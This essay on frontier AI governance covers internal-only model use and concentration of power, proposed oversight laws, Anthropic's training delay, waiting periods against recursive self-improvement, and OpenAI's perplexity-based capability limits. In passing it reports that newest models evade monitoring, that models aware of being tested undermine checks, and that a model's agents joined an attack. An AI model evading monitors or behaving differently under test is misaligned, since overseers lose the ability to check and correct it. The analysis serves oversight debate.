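Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research fear that a few people could use an internal model to gain power that nobody else notices or can limit. They treat this as a separate danger from scheming, because the model may do exactly what its owners want. Some steps in their argument have better evidence than others.

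The company starts with a stronger model than anyone outside can use. Measurements that OpenAI and METR published in November support this well, at least in some fields.

The company then uses the model for AI research, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. METR thinks this use explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though with wide uncertainty.

Faster research is supposed to help the leading company most and so widen its lead, which Stix and colleagues call a "winner takes all" dynamic. Suppose company A is 3 points ahead of company B on Epoch's capability index. If A improves by 30 points a year and B by 15, A's lead grows to 18 points in a year. But if B also improves by 30 points a year, the lead stays at 3 points, and B reaches A's present level in about five weeks.

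Meanwhile, fewer people can object. A company depends on its researchers, who can refuse work, resign or talk to the press, as Axios's sources did. If models take over most of the research, the company needs fewer of them. Customers can't complain about a model they have never seen, and California's regulator gets only a confidential summary. Stix and colleagues fear that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

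The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the leading company's lead will grow. For that to happen, AI has to speed up one company's research much more than its rivals', but the evidence so far points to several companies accelerating at once. OpenAI's pre-training results improved steeply in 2026, the same year METR found the acceleration at Anthropic. Amodei himself writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

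However, internal-only use could make this step more likely, because the company's staff could keep using its best models while rivals could no longer distil them. A weaker version of the argument doesn't require a single winner. If three companies keep pace and none releases its best models, power is concentrated in three companies instead of one. Altman and Brockman's defence of competition doesn't address this version.

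### More scrutiny of internal use

Outside oversight is the usual answer to hidden danger and concentrated power. Stix and colleagues recommended voluntary oversight measures in 2025. Amodei now wants oversight written into law, and it is a large part of his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the proposed rules. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to make serious incidents public. Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit the models, and independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its training, internal use and sale.

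SB 53 gives California no such power, and the White House framework covers models close to release. Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules than those in a federal law, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the regulations.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these requirements but doubts they will constrain companies, because a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53, which the company wrote separately from its own safety policy. He adds that trade secrets are one reason evaluators still lack the full access an employee has.

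His objection matters most to the concern about concentrated power. An evaluator who finds a hidden danger is useful even if the company makes the final decision, but the same few people still make it unless someone outside can overrule them. Giving an agency that authority moves some of the power to the government, which can also misuse it. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models without publishing its evidence. Amodei asks for clear procedures because of the risk of misuse, but he has so far published only an outline of the law.

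### Limits on training

Some of Axios's sources want companies to stop training new models entirely, but Amodei disagrees. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for slower improvement so that work on the risks could keep up. In the second, he calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states could get ahead, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't. Thezvi replies that Amodei gives no reason for his belief that AI can be built safely and doesn't explain how he would find out that it was wrong. Thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company.

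Anthropic has delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, while smaller research projects continue. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision.

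Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. But in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. So the delay is probably real, though there is only Anthropic's word for its exact length. A company can also keep improving its existing models through post-training while pre-training is paused.

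Amodei proposes another kind of limit, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. A law would require developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Human researchers could study the model in the meantime. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts work on safety and security.

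Under the rule, defenders at the Glasswing partners would have had Mythos Preview before the capability researchers building its successor. The partners had it by 7 April. If the wait had started on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got the model, the researchers could have used it from 25 April under a 60-day wait, or from 25 May under a 90-day wait.

Waiting slows the cycle but doesn't stop it, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. A tool that removes bad examples from training data could make the next model both better behaved and more capable, so someone would have to decide how to classify it.

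OpenAI wants a limit on capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain capability levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. One milestone for this would be a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects current methods for checking models to work less well as models become more aware of being tested. His statement, made under his own name, at least supports the direction of what Axios's anonymous sources said.

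Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November, proposing shared limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before exceeding a limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model does. A News reports their warning that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

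Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's plan relies on the government for enforcement, while OpenAI's depends on an agreement among competitors. OpenAI argues that common rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The rules would protect those developers only if the other companies signed on and violations could be detected.

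### Perplexity as the measure

To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI would use perplexity, the measure of how much unseen text surprises a model, along with other evaluations. Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and an older and a newer model give the correct tokens these probabilities:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
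| Older model | 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| Newer model | 80% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 0.70 | 2.0 |

The log-perplexity is the average of the natural logarithms of the four probabilities, without the minus sign. The perplexity is e raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects new and surprising abilities to appear when OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. The mathematical breakthroughs came at 0.76, and moving from there to 0.69 raises the typical probability given to the correct token only from 47% to 50%. If he is right, a very small improvement in prediction can be enough to produce a model that people no longer understand.

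The main argument for a limit based on perplexity is that it tracks the general ability from which unforeseen skills emerge, whereas a test for bioweapons knowledge can detect only the danger it was written for. Developers can also measure perplexity during pre-training, before the model has any tools. Tenobrus, a METR employee commenting in a personal capacity, was unsure that perplexity is the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. Thezvi, who quotes him, agrees that the measure is useful but thinks it leaves out at least half of what matters.

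Pachocki listed the main weaknesses himself, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- A score doesn't correspond to any particular task.
- The score misses gains made after pre-training, such as reasoning.
- No one knows the lowest possible score. Near that floor, ever smaller gains would stand for ever larger jumps in ability.

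The third weakness is the most damaging for a limit, because a company could stop pre-training at the agreed score and then make the model more capable by other means. A limit at 0.80 would have permitted GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, because its base model scores about 0.82.

Comparing models' scores is partly a technical problem, because log-perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total surprise over a passage is 200 units. If it splits the passage into 290 tokens, its log-perplexity is 200/290, or 0.69. If it uses longer tokens and splits the passage into 250, the same total gives 0.80. Developers now want low scores as a sign of progress, but a limit would give them a reason to raise their scores by using longer tokens, so that they could continue development. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens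 would prevent this. Developers would still need a common test text, and an outsider would have to run the test, since a company can make its model look weaker by choosing text that is hard to predict.

Other developers reacted cautiously to Pachocki's essay. Google DeepMind researchers doubted that a low score proves accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief, according to PYMNTS, said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Both objections are compatible with a common limit, but neither company committed to one.

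### Who sees a strong model first

By late 2026, a strong model usually reached people in roughly this order:

| Group | What it gains from early access |
|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Faster work, and first knowledge of what the model can do and where it fails |
| Automated systems inside the company | For the developer: code, training data and test results for the next model before outsiders have seen this one |
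| Evaluators and governments | Time to find dangers before launch; governments can also prepare their own defences and influence who comes next |
| Chosen partners | Weeks or months to repair their systems, and a commercial advantage over competitors without access |
| Verified users | Help that the public product refuses, in some cases for as long as the product exists |
| The public | Better tools for ordinary work, and direct experience of what AI can do before unrestricted copies spread |
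| Users of open-weight models | A copy they can change and run privately, which no company or government can withdraw |

The order of access varies. Staff and automated systems often start using a model at the same time, and some developers skip the partner preview. Open-weight users get a comparable model from another developer.

Early use inside the company is especially valuable because it can shorten the time to the next model. A bank that gets a model two months early can repair its software sooner, but it loses most of that advantage once everyone else has repaired theirs. The company's research team may use the same two months to start the next model with better code and more training data. Amodei's waiting period targets this research advantage, while partner programmes do not reduce it.

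### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is over a few factual questions. People who think the danger comes mainly from users have good reason to favour partner previews, filters and identity checks. If the model itself is the main danger, these measures help much less, and the important decisions come earlier, when the company trains the model and connects it to internal systems. The records that Axios's sources did not provide would help answer these questions, especially records of how often the newest models evade monitoring and whether a fix lasts.

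It also matters how soon other developers catch up. If an open-weight equivalent arrives about four months after a closed model, as Epoch's average suggests, defenders have little time to work and a company can't keep a dangerous ability to itself for long. A limit that only the leading companies observed would also protect the world only briefly. A longer lag would make withholding more effective, but also make the worry about private power more serious.

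Supporters of a head start assume that defenders can install fixes during those months. Glasswing's results support this assumption for companies that run their own services, but not for volunteer-run software.

The argument about power depends on whether AI speeds up one company's research more than its competitors'. Comparable measurements from several developers over a year or two could show whether the leader's advantage is growing.

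A limit on training works only if outsiders can verify what a company has trained and how capable it is. An inspector with access to the training servers could probably check a perplexity score. Checking that nobody used a new model for capability research during a 60-day wait would be harder, because the inspector would have to know what thousands of agents were working on.
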